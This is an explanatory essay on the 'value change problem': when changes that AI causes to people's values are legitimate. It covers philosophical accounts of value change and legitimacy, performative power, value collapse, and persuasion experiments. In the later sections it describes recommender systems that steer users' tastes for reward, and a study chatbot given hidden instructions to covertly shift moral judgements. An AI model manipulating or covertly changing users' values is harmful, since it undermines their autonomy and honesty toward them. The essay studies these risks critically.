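# The value change problem: which AI-induced changes to human values are legitimate

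## What is the value change problem, and do human values really change?

The value change problem, as the researcher Nora Ammann describes it, is how to design AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes to people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. What people care about changes over their lives, and AI systems that recommend videos, answer questions and advise on decisions can affect how it changes. A chatbot would cause illegitimate change if it manipulated a user out of her religion. An assistant might prevent legitimate change if it only ever suggested things a user already liked. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, whatever value the person ends up with.

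The argument, in the outline that Ammann gives in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, has three premises:

- Human values are malleable.
- Some value changes are legitimate and others are not.
- AI systems can affect the course of people's value changes, and will become more able to.

From these, Ammann concludes that anyone who wants AI to serve human values has to deal with both dangers, illegitimate value change and the blocking of legitimate value change. She adapted the argument from longer academic work for philosophers and published it in October 2023 as a series of posts on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, makes the same argument.

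The value change problem belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and ethical principles. A value here is something a person cares about and reasons from, such as honesty or the welfare of animals. A preference is narrower, a ranking of one option above another. Preferences show up in choices and ratings, which is why engineers tend to work with them. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system acts and a rule called the reward function scores its behaviour. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes alignment training of this sort, in which researchers reward a model for being honest and acting ethically, and punish it for the opposite.

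Many people in the field know that human values change, which complicates all this. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025), for example, treats values as dynamic and calls for AI systems to adapt when those values shift. Ammann has the further worry that the system adapting to a shift may also have caused it.

### What counts as a change of values

The first premise is value malleability, the claim that human values can change and typically do. The rest of the argument depends on it, since nobody can manipulate or obstruct a change that cannot happen. Ammann's *Premise one* (2023) defends it at length and describes three forms the change can take. In the first, one value replaces another, as when Anna, who used to eat meat, comes to think that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. In the second, which Ammann calls value development, a person adds a new value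 to an old one, as when Bob still prizes courage but comes to prize compassion as well. In the third, a person refines a value they already have. Clara once took honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, but later decides that misleading people without saying anything literally false is dishonest too.

For Ammann, a real value change must show in how the person reasons and behaves, and it must be one that could, "in the relevant sense", have gone differently. Clara might have refined her idea of honesty differently, by deciding that white lies are fine, or by coming to care whether people tell the truth gladly or only from duty. Someone who acts against her values at gunpoint has not changed them.

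The condition depends heavily on the words "in the relevant sense", which Ammann admits hide some nuance. Her examples suggest a fairly modest reading, in which the same person, with the same starting inclinations but different experiences, would have ended up with different values. On that reading, the condition doesn't depend on any view about free will. Even if every event has a sufficient cause, a person's values could still depend on what happens to her.

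### Latent values and new situations

The most obvious evidence that human values change is that children do not have the values of the adults they become. A child who loves animals and wants to be a vet might turn to music and want to be a violinist. Few children have any view on pacifism or marriage. A defender of fixed values can accept that people's answers change with age and still argue that the adult's values were already latent in the child, and that growing up merely brought them out. Polling people at various ages, which one reader of the post, VeritableCB, thought would settle the matter, would therefore show only whether their answers change.

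Ammann answers the theory of latent values with the example of a child who recoils from all violence. The child might grow into a pacifist, or into a realist who thinks violence stays low only where the state has a monopoly on force. If the outcome is already settled but observers can't see it, the theory adds a hidden entity that doesn't help anyone predict what she will value. If the outcome instead depends on her experiences, her early inclination makes some futures more likely without fixing any of them, which means her values are malleable.

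The objection that latent values predict nothing is a decent reason to prefer the rival account, which explains the same facts with fewer assumptions, but it does not prove that latent values don't exist. Ammann does not need to reject them altogether, since she allows that some apparent changes really are discoveries. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, makes a similar distinction. Its rubric lists helping a user discover values they already held separately from moral learning that may change their position.

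Ammann writes that if she could give only one argument for malleability, it would be the one from open-endedness. People have limited memory, attention and reasoning, so nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, and people keep running into situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. To get on in such a world they must form new attitudes, and forming an attitude to something truly new is a value change. Many of her examples come from technology. Modern contraception raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that earlier generations had not faced in that form, and artificial wombs, if they are developed, would raise new questions about parenthood. Anyone who holds that every such attitude was latent has to believe that people carry a representation of everything they will ever judge.

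That last step is too quick, because a person can hold a value that will one day apply to artificial wombs without ever having imagined one. Someone who cares about the welfare of children could first hear of the device at forty, ask what it would do for children, and reach a firm view without acquiring any new value. The argument shows that bounded people must form new attitudes, but a new attitude is a new value only if the old values didn't already dictate it. People who come to care about something their earlier values could not have led them to would be better evidence, and Ammann turns to two philosophers who describe such people.

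### Parents and music students

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns experiences that teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also alter her core preferences. Becoming a parent, Paul's central case, does both. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, only teaches her what it is like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* repeats Paul's example that someone who hears that durian smells like dead rats still doesn't know what eating it is like or how she will value it.

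Paul asks how this affects rational choice. The standard theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates the method with a bet at even odds that wins $105 or loses $100. Its expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, so someone who maximises expected value should take it. A woman deciding whether to have a child cannot do this calculation, because she does not know what parenthood will be like and so cannot assign it a value. Even with a good guess, she would still have to decide whether to use her present preferences or those she would have as a mother.

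Many philosophers think Paul overstates the difficulty. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Richard Pettigrew proposes gathering data on how people's preferences shift after such experiences, then combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves into a single weighted scale. Paul objects that this treats one's future self as a third party. This dispute hardly affects whether values are malleable, because it is about whether people can foresee the change and choose it rationally. Pettigrew's proposal assumes that preferences do change.

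In Paul's cases the change mostly happens to the person, whereas Agnes Callard writes about people who work to change their own values, which she calls aspiration. Her stock example is a student in a music appreciation class. *Aspiration*, a review of her 2018 book in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes the student struggling to stay awake at symphonies because she wants to become the kind of person who enjoys them. She cannot cite a love of classical music as her reason, because she doesn't feel it yet. In her chapter *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that the student acts on a proleptic reason, one that rests on a partial grasp of a good she cannot yet fully appreciate. The student knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to repair it.

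Callard also responds to the suspicion that such people are only serving values they already had. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, she distinguishes the aspirant, who acquires values she did not have before, from the "self-cultivator", who picks up habits, skills or desires that further her existing values and so becomes a more coherent version of herself. A sceptic can still ask how aspiration starts. If a music student already enjoys some music, the class may only strengthen that taste, and if she enjoys none, it is hard to say what guides her. This is a fair objection to Callard, who wants aspiration to be a distinctive kind of rationality. It is less of a problem for Ammann, because a faint liking that grows until it shapes someone's evenings and friendships is a substantial change in what she cares about, whether or not the resulting value counts as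 new.

### The objection that only the means change

An objection that is harder to answer is that all these stories may be true but show changes only in instrumental values, while terminal values stay the same. LessWrong readers know this distinction from the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. If a woman wants to give her sister penicillin only because she expects it to cure her, that wish is instrumental, and it would vanish if she stopped expecting a cure. A terminal value is one she holds for its own sake.

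Ammann illustrates the objection with two examples. In the first, you like chocolates and want a yellow box because you think it contains some. When you learn that the box is empty, you stop wanting it, but you like chocolate as much as before. In the second, Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds, but he may simply have found a new source of pleasure, which he valued from the start. The objection seems to apply to Anna the vegetarian too: if she always minded suffering and has just learned how much of it farm animals endure, only her beliefs have changed.

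Expected utility theory, the formal account of choice behind the calculation about the bet, gives some theorists a reason to see things this way. It judges a rational agent's choices by a given set of preferences. Ammann notes that under this theory any value change must count as undesirable or as a failure of rationality. Theorists who accept it will therefore want to say that a change that looks sensible was never a change of values.

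Her reply distinguishes two meanings of "fundamental". If it means only that some values are harder to change than others, she agrees that such values exist, and suggests that not wanting to go hungry is probably one. But the objection succeeds only if fundamental values never change and everything else we value is a strategy for serving them. Her first argument against this stronger claim is that no observation could count against it, because a theorist can explain any change by positing a higher value that stayed constant. If someone stops valuing chocolate, the constant value could be tasty food, and if that changes too, it could be pleasure.

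She also argues that the higher values become so abstract that they lose their content. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help anyone predict whether he will take to jazz, and it wouldn't help Garry either. His friend Harriet, who loves poetry, can interest him in it by describing what moves her in a poem, but not by recommending poetry as an effective strategy for pleasure. Ammann cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who denies that people can reason well about the good without rich, specific evaluative terms.

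The complaint about explaining too much is the better of the two, but it only works against someone who invents a terminal value after each change. A more careful opponent could write down a short list of terminal values in advance and stick to it. That theory would be testable, so Ammann's complaint would no longer apply, but her opponent would have to show that the list accounts for the new parent and the music student. The point about Harriet is true, but it only concerns which descriptions help people deliberate, and a description can be correct without doing that. Ammann herself claims only to be unconvinced by the objection for now.

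A commenter on the last post of the sequence rejects its premises. The commenter writes that Ammann describes change in instrumental values, and that people don't want the terminal values they endorse to change. This is a familiar objection, but the commenter also concedes that people are not coherent enough to have immutable terminal values, and that their values do drift. The commenter's remaining claim is that people ought to work out what their terminal values are and then keep them fixed.

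Ammann's two replies do not answer that, because both are objections to the claim that terminal values *are* fixed. Someone who accepts that they drift can still regard the drift as a misfortune. One example is Derek Parfit's young Russian, whose story the Stanford Encyclopedia entry retells. He is a socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that he will lose his ideals when he does, and he tells his wife to regard him as dead if that happens.

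Later in the sequence, Ammann comes closer to a reply when she borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have so often been wrong about what is valuable that they should protect their ability to change their minds. The commenter could accept this while people are still searching for their terminal values, and disagree with her only once the search is over. Until then, the two have more in common than the comment suggests, since a manipulative AI could corrupt the search. The commenter also allows that views about how to organise society should change over time, guided by "meta-values" about how they should change. Such meta-values serve much the same purpose as a standard of legitimacy.

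Ammann also puts the question in terms of direction of fit, an idea that philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe. Beliefs are meant to fit the world, whereas values guide us in changing the world to fit them. If I believe that the fence is white and it is bare wood, I should change my belief. If I want the fence to be white and it is bare wood, I should paint it.

This division is less clear when values can change, because if the world and someone's values don't match, it is no longer obvious which should change. Someone who never lets the world alter her values rules out every change of the kind that Anna, Bob and Clara went through, but if she always lets it, she has no grounds to object to a skilled propagandist. The same ambiguity arises when an AI system is rewarded for how satisfied a person is, because its reward rises both when it gives her what she wants and when she comes to want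 what it gives her.

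## What makes a change of values legitimate?

If an AI system can earn its reward by changing what people want, its designers need to know which changes are acceptable. One option is to judge a change by whether the person ended up with better values. Ammann doubts that this makes sense, because a value change also changes the standard by which the person would judge the result. In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist dreads losing his ideals, but once he is rich he might think he had been naive.

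Ammann asks instead how the change came about. She takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures behind an institution. A fairly elected government is legitimate even if it governs badly, and a general who seizes power doesn't become legitimate by governing well. Likewise, a value change can be legitimate even if it leaves someone with terrible values, if they came to those values freely. One commenter on the post would therefore tolerate a very wide range of values and rule out anything beyond it as a matter of common sense. A reply points out that common sense has changed dramatically over the centuries, which makes it a poor basis for setting limits.

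### Three routes to jazz

Ammann's test has two parts. The first is self-determination, or how much the person undergoing the change directs the process. The second is course-correction, or that person's ability to slow, stop or redirect the change. Ammann calls the test a starting point and wants to try it on harder cases from parenting and education. She allows for degrees of legitimacy and for grey areas. Her wider argument depends only on there being a real difference between legitimate and illegitimate changes, even if people disagree about where it lies.

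She illustrates the test with three people who come to love jazz. Because they all end up with the same value, any moral difference between them must come from how they acquired it.

Daniel goes to a jazz concert with a friend who loves the music. He gets bored and sleeps through parts of it, but he suspects he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first, but eventually he loves jazz as his friend does. He is an aspirant in Callard's sense. He passes both parts of the test because nobody forced him to start and he could have given up at any point.

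Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members, including Elsa, love the music. She may have chosen freely to attend the first few meetings, but after that the cult exploits her psychological make-up, and she can hardly direct what happens to her or turn back. Her change of values fails both parts, and would fail them just as badly if the cult had taught her to love charity.

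The commenter who proposed outer limits dislikes this example, partly because real cults keep very few of their recruits. A more interesting objection is that people absorb the values of almost any group they join, first as a pretense and later sincerely, and that we routinely accept this. Someone who starts a new job and gradually comes to share her colleagues' values hasn't directed the process much, though she could usually leave. Elsa's case is too extreme to help us judge whether the employee's change of values is legitimate.

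Finley's case is closer to ordinary life. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks which videos a platform shows, suggests many videos about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books on jazz. Ammann finds this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley watched the videos passively, without acting on any inkling of the value of jazz. The company's economic interests shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's horizons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to step back and reconsider. Still, Finley could close the app, and the platform did nothing comparable to what the cult did to Elsa.

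The case is ambiguous partly because Finley scores low on self-determination and fairly well on course-correction, and Ammann gives no rule for combining the two. She also counts the company's motives against the change, although neither part of the test mentions motives. If a flatmate had left a jazz station on all day, Finley would have been just as passive, and few people would object. Perhaps the motive matters only because a company that profits from viewing has a reason to make stopping difficult. In that case, judging the change requires knowing how difficult it was for Finley to stop. But if shaping someone's tastes for profit is wrong in itself, the test needs a third part that covers motives.

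### Pills, a bridge and a button for peace

The commenter who dislikes the cult example looks for a simpler rule, but two candidates face counterexamples. The first is that a change is illegitimate whenever something physically enters a person's body and alters her brain. If an iron rod goes through someone's skull and her personality changes, the change is plainly illegitimate, and the same seems true of heroin. But the rule would also count antidepressants as illegitimate, and few people would deny them to the depressed. The second candidate is that such a change is legitimate if the person takes the drug voluntarily. But a patient might voluntarily take a drug that helps most people and find that it gives her schizophrenia.

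Ammann's test handles all of these cases. The injured woman did not direct the change and could not stop it. The patient on antidepressants chose the treatment and can usually come off it. The unlucky patient chose to take a pill, but she did not choose the change it caused and cannot direct it.

The commenter's last example, from Scott Alexander's LessWrong essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, is much harder. Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He accepts the same sum for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, but the Gandhi who decides about the sixth is already 5% less reluctant, so he minds the next step less. If each successive Gandhi is willing to slip another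 5%, he eventually becomes a murderer anyway.

Gandhi chooses every pill, knows what it does and can stop whenever he likes, so every step passes Ammann's test. But the pills weaken his wish to stop, and being able to stop doesn't protect him once he no longer wants to. Alexander suggests that Gandhi bind himself in advance, for instance by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Doing so would deliberately constrain a future self who disagrees with him, and the commenter doesn't know whether that is legitimate either.

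Ammann could require every step to be acceptable to the person who took the first one. But legitimacy would then depend on the earlier self's values, and she turned to process to avoid that. The requirement would also make it illegitimate for a bigot to gradually lose, over years of making friends, prejudices he would once have fought to keep. Ammann concedes in the post that self-determination does not fully explain legitimacy, and the Gandhi case is a good example of what it leaves out.

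Another commenter asks about changes that can't be stopped halfway. Suppose someone wants to change, and would still want to if she knew more and had thought it through, but once she starts she has to finish, as on a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle could injure her. The commenter would call such a change illegitimate but acceptable. Ammann sees the appeal, since people can benefit from committing themselves for a while. But she has doubts about relying on the approval of an idealised, better-informed self, because there may be several such selves and in practice nobody knows what they would accept.

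The bridge is a stronger objection to the test than her reply suggests, because having a child is a similar case. Parents cannot stop halfway, and their values may change profoundly, yet it would be absurd to call the change illegitimate when they chose to have the child. So course-correction can't be a strict requirement. It works better as a safeguard, which matters less when the person made a free and informed choice at the outset. If Paul is right about parenthood, even "informed" has to be a loose standard here.

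Ammann admits that her criterion is limited in ambition and rules out some changes that look good from many points of view. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the process somehow secured legitimacy for everybody involved. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. The button is easier to refuse than the bridge, since whoever presses it decides for everyone else. Refusing it still has a serious downside, because the victims of the wars it would have prevented had no say either.

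A commenter on a later post worries that powerful people have long shaped our values for their own ends. Leaders stir up jingoism, and the commenter suspects that employers have instilled much of the importance people attach to their careers. Ammann agrees, and replies that nobody escapes their local ideology and the best anyone can do is look for processes that sometimes push past its limits. This weakens any claim that a change is legitimate because the person chose it, since someone else may have shaped the values behind that choice. It weakens the idea of course-correction less, because people can be more or less able to correct course wherever their values came from.

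### Whether the person would disown the value

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman asks when our values count as our own, given that nobody is self-made. He looks at how a person came to have their values. It is not enough that the values fit together, because brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, or even a coherent whole life.

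Mele quotes Christman's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance was not influenced by anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception. Elsa fails the second condition if, as seems likely, the cult's drugs and techniques also stopped her from thinking clearly about what was happening.

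Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, later asked instead whether a person who reflected on a trait in light of how it developed would feel deeply alienated from it, and want to reject it and resist its effects. He imagines a revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being tortured by kidnappers, and who then discovers that the torture is the only reason she is devoted to the cause. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. The test concerns her attitude to the trait, given its history, not her attitude to the history itself. For example, someone can think her upbringing was too strict and still accept how she turned out.

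This makes Elsa's case less clear-cut. Suppose she leaves the cult, the drugs wear off and she learns exactly what the cult did to her. If she then rejects jazz, her love of it was not her own. If she loathes the cult but still loves jazz, Christman's account implies that she is now autonomous with respect to jazz, provided that no lingering influence guarantees the result of her reflection. Finley would probably be untroubled by a frank explanation of how recommender systems work and keep going to concerts, so Christman's account gives a clearer answer in Finley's case than Ammann's test does.

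Christman asks whether a person's value is now her own, while Ammann asks whether she acquired it in an acceptable way. Both can be right about Elsa, because the cult wronged her even if she keeps the records. Ammann's question matters more for anyone designing an AI system, because a designer who asked only Christman's could defend manipulating people as long as they would keep the new value after learning the truth.

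The proviso about lingering influence also matters a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the worry that manipulation can distort a person's reflection as badly as the desires she reflects on. Christman excludes reflection under drugs, torture or intimidation, or after an education that left very little room for questions. But most influences are milder, and deciding which of them distort reflection requires something close to the test of legitimacy we were looking for.

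The same entry describes philosophers who demand more than Christman does. They hold that a person is not autonomous while others severely constrain her choices, even if she freely chose to live that way. Critics reply that this builds in a view about which ways of life are acceptable. Ammann faces a mild form of the same dispute. Because she values being able to reverse a change, she has to count a lifelong religious vow as less legitimate than a hobby, other things being equal.

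### Socratic questioning

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) asks how an AI system could change people's views on almost anything and still leave those views their own. By a view he means a judgement about what is true or what to do. His model is Socratic dialogue, in which one person questions another. He contrasts it with rhetoric, which aims to change views for some practical purpose, whether or not this helps anyone find the truth. He thinks the recommender systems behind social media have automated much of rhetoric.

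Koralus argues that a view we revise in response to questions can still be our own, because we answer them using our own judgement, whoever asks. He uses a standard example from introductory philosophy courses. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. At noon you look at your watch, which reads noon, and you believe it, but the watch is broken. Do you know that it is noon? Most people conclude that they don't, although the belief is true and justified, and so they revise their view of knowledge. For Koralus, the revised view is their own whether they thought of the case themselves or a tutor put it to them. He calls the goal erotetic equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgement would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered.

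Elsa's cult clearly fails this test. It uses drugs rather than questions, it wants devotion rather than truth, and Elsa might lose her enthusiasm if she asked herself whether she would like the music without the group. Holding seminars would not be enough to pass, because Koralus also requires the questioner to aim at helping the person reach a judgement that holds up. He adds this requirement because a sophist can look like a philosopher. A good tutor's opinions influence which questions she asks, but she leaves the student free to answer them differently than she would.

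That requirement is hard to check in an AI system, since a tutor and a sophist can ask the same question and the person answering may not see the difference. The model also explains changes in people's judgements better than changes in what they love. Daniel came to love jazz by listening to it for weeks, without anyone questioning him. Koralus allows that observations can raise issues just as questions do, so perhaps listening kept leading Daniel to question his opinion that jazz was boring, but this is a strained description of learning to hear something. Koralus writes that philosophy appears to be the only general paradigm of change that preserves autonomy, and Daniel's example suggests there is at least one more. The proposal is more convincing as a standard for AI systems that advise people than as a general account of legitimacy. Some AI researchers set autonomy aside and compare a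 change with the natural preference shift, which is how a person's preferences would have changed if the system had done nothing.

### The harm of blocking a change

Ammann argues that preventing Daniel's change would be wrong, at least under certain circumstances. This doesn't follow from the change being legitimate. She imagines a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from pursuits like his, and says most accounts would call this a kind of social authoritarianism.

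She appeals to two ideas of freedom. Philip Pettit's republican freedom is freedom from arbitrary power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. On the republican view they are not free, because he could start whipping them whenever he liked. Charles Taylor, in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985), defends a more demanding idea, that people are free only to the extent that they have shaped their own lives. The encyclopedia's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares such ideas with the view that liberty is simply a matter of how many options someone has. On the more demanding view, it is more about taking the right options for the right reasons.

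Ammann adds that three well-known arguments support the freedom to change one's values. Kant tells people to act as they would want everyone to act, so if I want to keep my own ability to change my values, I should want you to keep yours. Rawls asks what society people would design if they didn't know their place in it, and Ammann thinks they would protect this ability for everyone. Mill defended free speech by pointing to past errors, and later commentators extend his argument to the freedom to revise one's plans for life.

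Most of this supports a right against arbitrary interference, which few people would dispute. The harder case is an assistant that only suggests things its user already likes. It forbids nothing, and she can go to any concert she pleases. Pettit objects to unchecked power even when nobody uses it, and a company that decides what millions of people see may have such power. But even if the company were made accountable, its assistant could still narrow users' tastes. Kant's principle, as Ammann uses it, applies only to people who want to keep the ability to change, and the commenter who wants terminal values fixed for good might gladly give up that ability. People designing a society in Rawls's way might ask for more than non-interference, such as an education that introduces them to unfamiliar things, but Ammann doesn't argue for this.

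On Taylor's view, freedom means having shaped one's own life, so a woman who never meets anything new may be less free even though no one stands in her way. This view is controversial because once freedom depends on making the right choices, other people may claim to know which choices those are. Mill's argument avoids that difficulty. People who never encounter challenges to their values are unlikely to find out if those values are wrong, whether a censor or a helpful assistant keeps the challenges away. That gives everyone a reason to want AI systems that leave room for surprise, but it doesn't show that a company has violated a user's rights if its assistant never surprises her.

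## How could AI systems change people's values or stop them changing, and what has been measured?

Ammann describes a mechanism for each of the two dangers. A system that predicts what people want may change them so that they become easier to predict. A system that pursues an explicit measure of what people value may stop them from noticing what the measure leaves out. She supports both mainly with examples, but by late 2026 several teams had run experiments on whether conversations with AI change what people think and care about.

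### Predicting people and steering them

Ammann describes the first mechanism in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, the fourth post in her sequence. A video platform makes money by predicting what each viewer will watch. It can improve its predictions by learning more about viewers or by influencing them to watch what it predicted. Traffic forecasts, an example in *Performative Prediction* (2023), can also influence what they predict, because publishing them changes where people drive.

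To describe this influence, Ammann uses a measure that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed in *Performative Power* (2022). They had antitrust regulators in mind, who struggle to say where one digital market ends and another begins. Performative power is how much a firm running an algorithm can change the behaviour of the people who use it:

P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a record of what user u does now, such as her weekly hours of political videos. z_f(u) is what that record would be if the firm took some action f, such as changing its ranking algorithm, and "dist" is the distance between the two. E is the expected value, used because her response is partly random. Dividing the sum over users by their number, |U|, gives the average change, and "sup" gives the largest average across the firm's possible actions.

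Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that fits its predictions to existing data with one that also accounts for how people will respond to those predictions. The second firm can steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They prove that steering can reduce a firm's prediction error by at most 4LP, where L is how sharply the error responds to changes in the data and P is the firm's performative power, meaning how much it can change people's behaviour. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering.

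Ammann's example is an AI assistant that narrows someone's tastes until she always asks for burger and fries. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a diner likes five dishes equally and picks one at random each evening. The assistant's best guess will be right 20% of the time, however much data it collects. If it can get her to order burger and fries four times in five, guessing that dish every evening will be right 80% of the time. Its error rate has fallen from 80% to 20% without it learning anything about her. Suppose also that the other four dishes equally share the remaining fifth of her orders. The burger has then gained 60 percentage points and each of the others has lost 15. Adding the sizes of these changes gives a distance of 1.2 out of a maximum of 2, so the assistant's performative power over her is at least 1.2.

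Ammann counts such a change as illegitimate even if nobody intended any harm. The diner played no active part in it, and the order in which an app lists its suggestions can make the change harder for her to reverse.

Performative power measures behaviour, which can change without a change in values. A diner may order more burgers because they come first on the app's list, then go back to curry when she deletes the app. Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating a platform's power from how many people change what they consume when the top two items swap places, but someone who clicks on whatever is at the top has not acquired a new value. Ammann accepts in a footnote that some of the change in behaviour will not be value change, but she expects a non-trivial part of it to be.

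The measure is more useful for showing which firms to worry about. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopolist has the most performative power when it can tailor its decisions to each user. Good alternatives reduce that power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. A personal assistant tailors everything it does, and a user who has confided in one for years may not see a rival as a substitute.

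### Side effects and incentives

A researcher who co-wrote *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* disputes parts of this account in a comment under the post, calling it a small misconception that recommenders will try to make people more predictable. Most recommenders look only one step ahead and pick the item the user is most likely to engage with now. Clickbait may get that click but make the user less predictable later. Even when a system plans further ahead, its training favours high reward, which may not come from predictable people. For instance, a delivery service that earns a fee on every order might earn the most from a customer who craves something new each night, even though her next order would be hard to guess.

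The commenter also separates side effects from influence that the system's objective rewards. Ammann cites studies of popularity bias, in which recommendations become less diverse, as evidence for her mechanism. The commenter considers this mostly a side effect, comparable to the way television changed how people produce and consume information. The commenter is more worried about rewarded influence, which arises when engineers use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, because the system can then raise its score by changing the user's future tastes.

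The commenter's last objection is that performative power makes the problem look like the fault of profit-seeking companies. A well-intentioned company would still have to specify what its assistant should aim for, and nobody knows how to specify which changes to a user's values are legitimate. Training could then produce an assistant that exploits errors in the company's specification.

Ammann largely agrees, and says she should have made clear that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with the economic incentives of the firms that use it. But she adds that whether an influence is a side effect depends on what one counts as part of the optimiser. A recommender that optimises only one step ahead may have no incentive to change people, while the market around it encourages changing them. She also imagines an economy so dependent on advanced AI that, as a whole,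 it rewards changing people, even if no single system within it does.

Burger and fries is only one possible outcome, since a system might gain as much by making people restless. The broader worry remains, and in the commenter's version it no longer depends on anyone's greed. Ammann's point about boundaries also matters in practice, because an auditor who inspected only the recommender might find no incentive to influence users. The auditor would also need to know how the company decides which versions of the recommender to keep.

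The commenter describes systems that profit from changing users as having incentives to manipulate them. Preference manipulation overlaps with illegitimate value change, but the two are different. Manipulating someone ordinarily means trying to influence her in a way she would object to. Illegitimate value change can be unintended, since a side effect counts if it changes what someone cares about and gives her little control over the process. Manipulation can also leave values unchanged, as when a shop tricks a customer into preferring the more expensive of two kettles, or prevent them from changing, as when a cult manipulates a doubting member into staying. Some rewarded influence is harmless. A maths app that developers reward for its pupils' enthusiasm has an incentive to change what they care about, and it may do so by teaching well.

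### How a metric takes over

Ammann's second mechanism, which blocks legitimate change, is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. It happens when explicit measures of a value narrow people's attention until they neglect what the measures leave out. Our values guide what we notice, so someone who values curiosity tends to spot it in others. When a school adopts grade averages as its measure of a good education, students and teachers get a sharper idea of what to attend to and what they can ignore. Grades are a poor guide to wisdom, curiosity or a sense of civic duty, so people attend to these less.

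Any first attempt to measure what matters will be incomplete. People usually improve a measure by noticing where it goes wrong, but following it draws their attention away from its flaws. For example, a student who reads only what will be on the exam doesn't find out what else she might have loved. The measure then goes uncorrected, and in time she comes to think that a good education means good grades.

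Ammann expects AI to make this worse by pursuing measures more effectively and bringing them into more areas of life. She gives the example of a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. The system applies the company's existing criteria, and it is better than a human recruiter at finding people who meet them and ignoring people who don't. A recruiter might come across an unusual candidate and realise that the company should have been looking for something else. This becomes less likely as the system takes over more of the decision. The assistant that only suggests what its user already likes could have the same effect in private life.

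Ammann claims only that explicit values tend to have this effect in practice, not that they always do. She also allows that people who write down their values might strengthen their ability to spot errors in some other way. The hiring case looks fairly easy to fix this way, because the company could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system had rejected and revise its criteria if they turned out well. A personal assistant could likewise make an occasional random suggestion, though a company that scored it on how often users took its suggestions would be tempted to remove the feature.

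The account is plausible, but it relies on illustrative examples. A student who cares only about grades may have lost her curiosity because of them, or she may never have had much. To tell which, researchers would have to study people before and after they adopt a measure such as grades, and the experiments on AI conversations have not done this.

### Opinions and moral judgements

Some of those experiments measure political opinions, which can change while values stay the same. A voter may change her mind about a policy because she has learned something about its effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.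 The results are also little help in judging whether the persuasion was legitimate, since good arguments persuade people too.

Covert persuasion is more relevant to legitimacy, because it is hard to resist an influence one doesn't know about. Teng, Zhong and colleagues tested it on moral judgements in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

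When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among the 47 people who completed the follow-up fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the chat, and was 6.81 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but only 26 people had given ratings low enough to be included. Ratings in the neutral rounds did not change significantly.

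Some of this could be ordinary drift, since people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one next time, and the chatbot always pushed towards moderate ratings. The neutral rounds might not show this drift, because they mixed high and low ratings, which could have drifted in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

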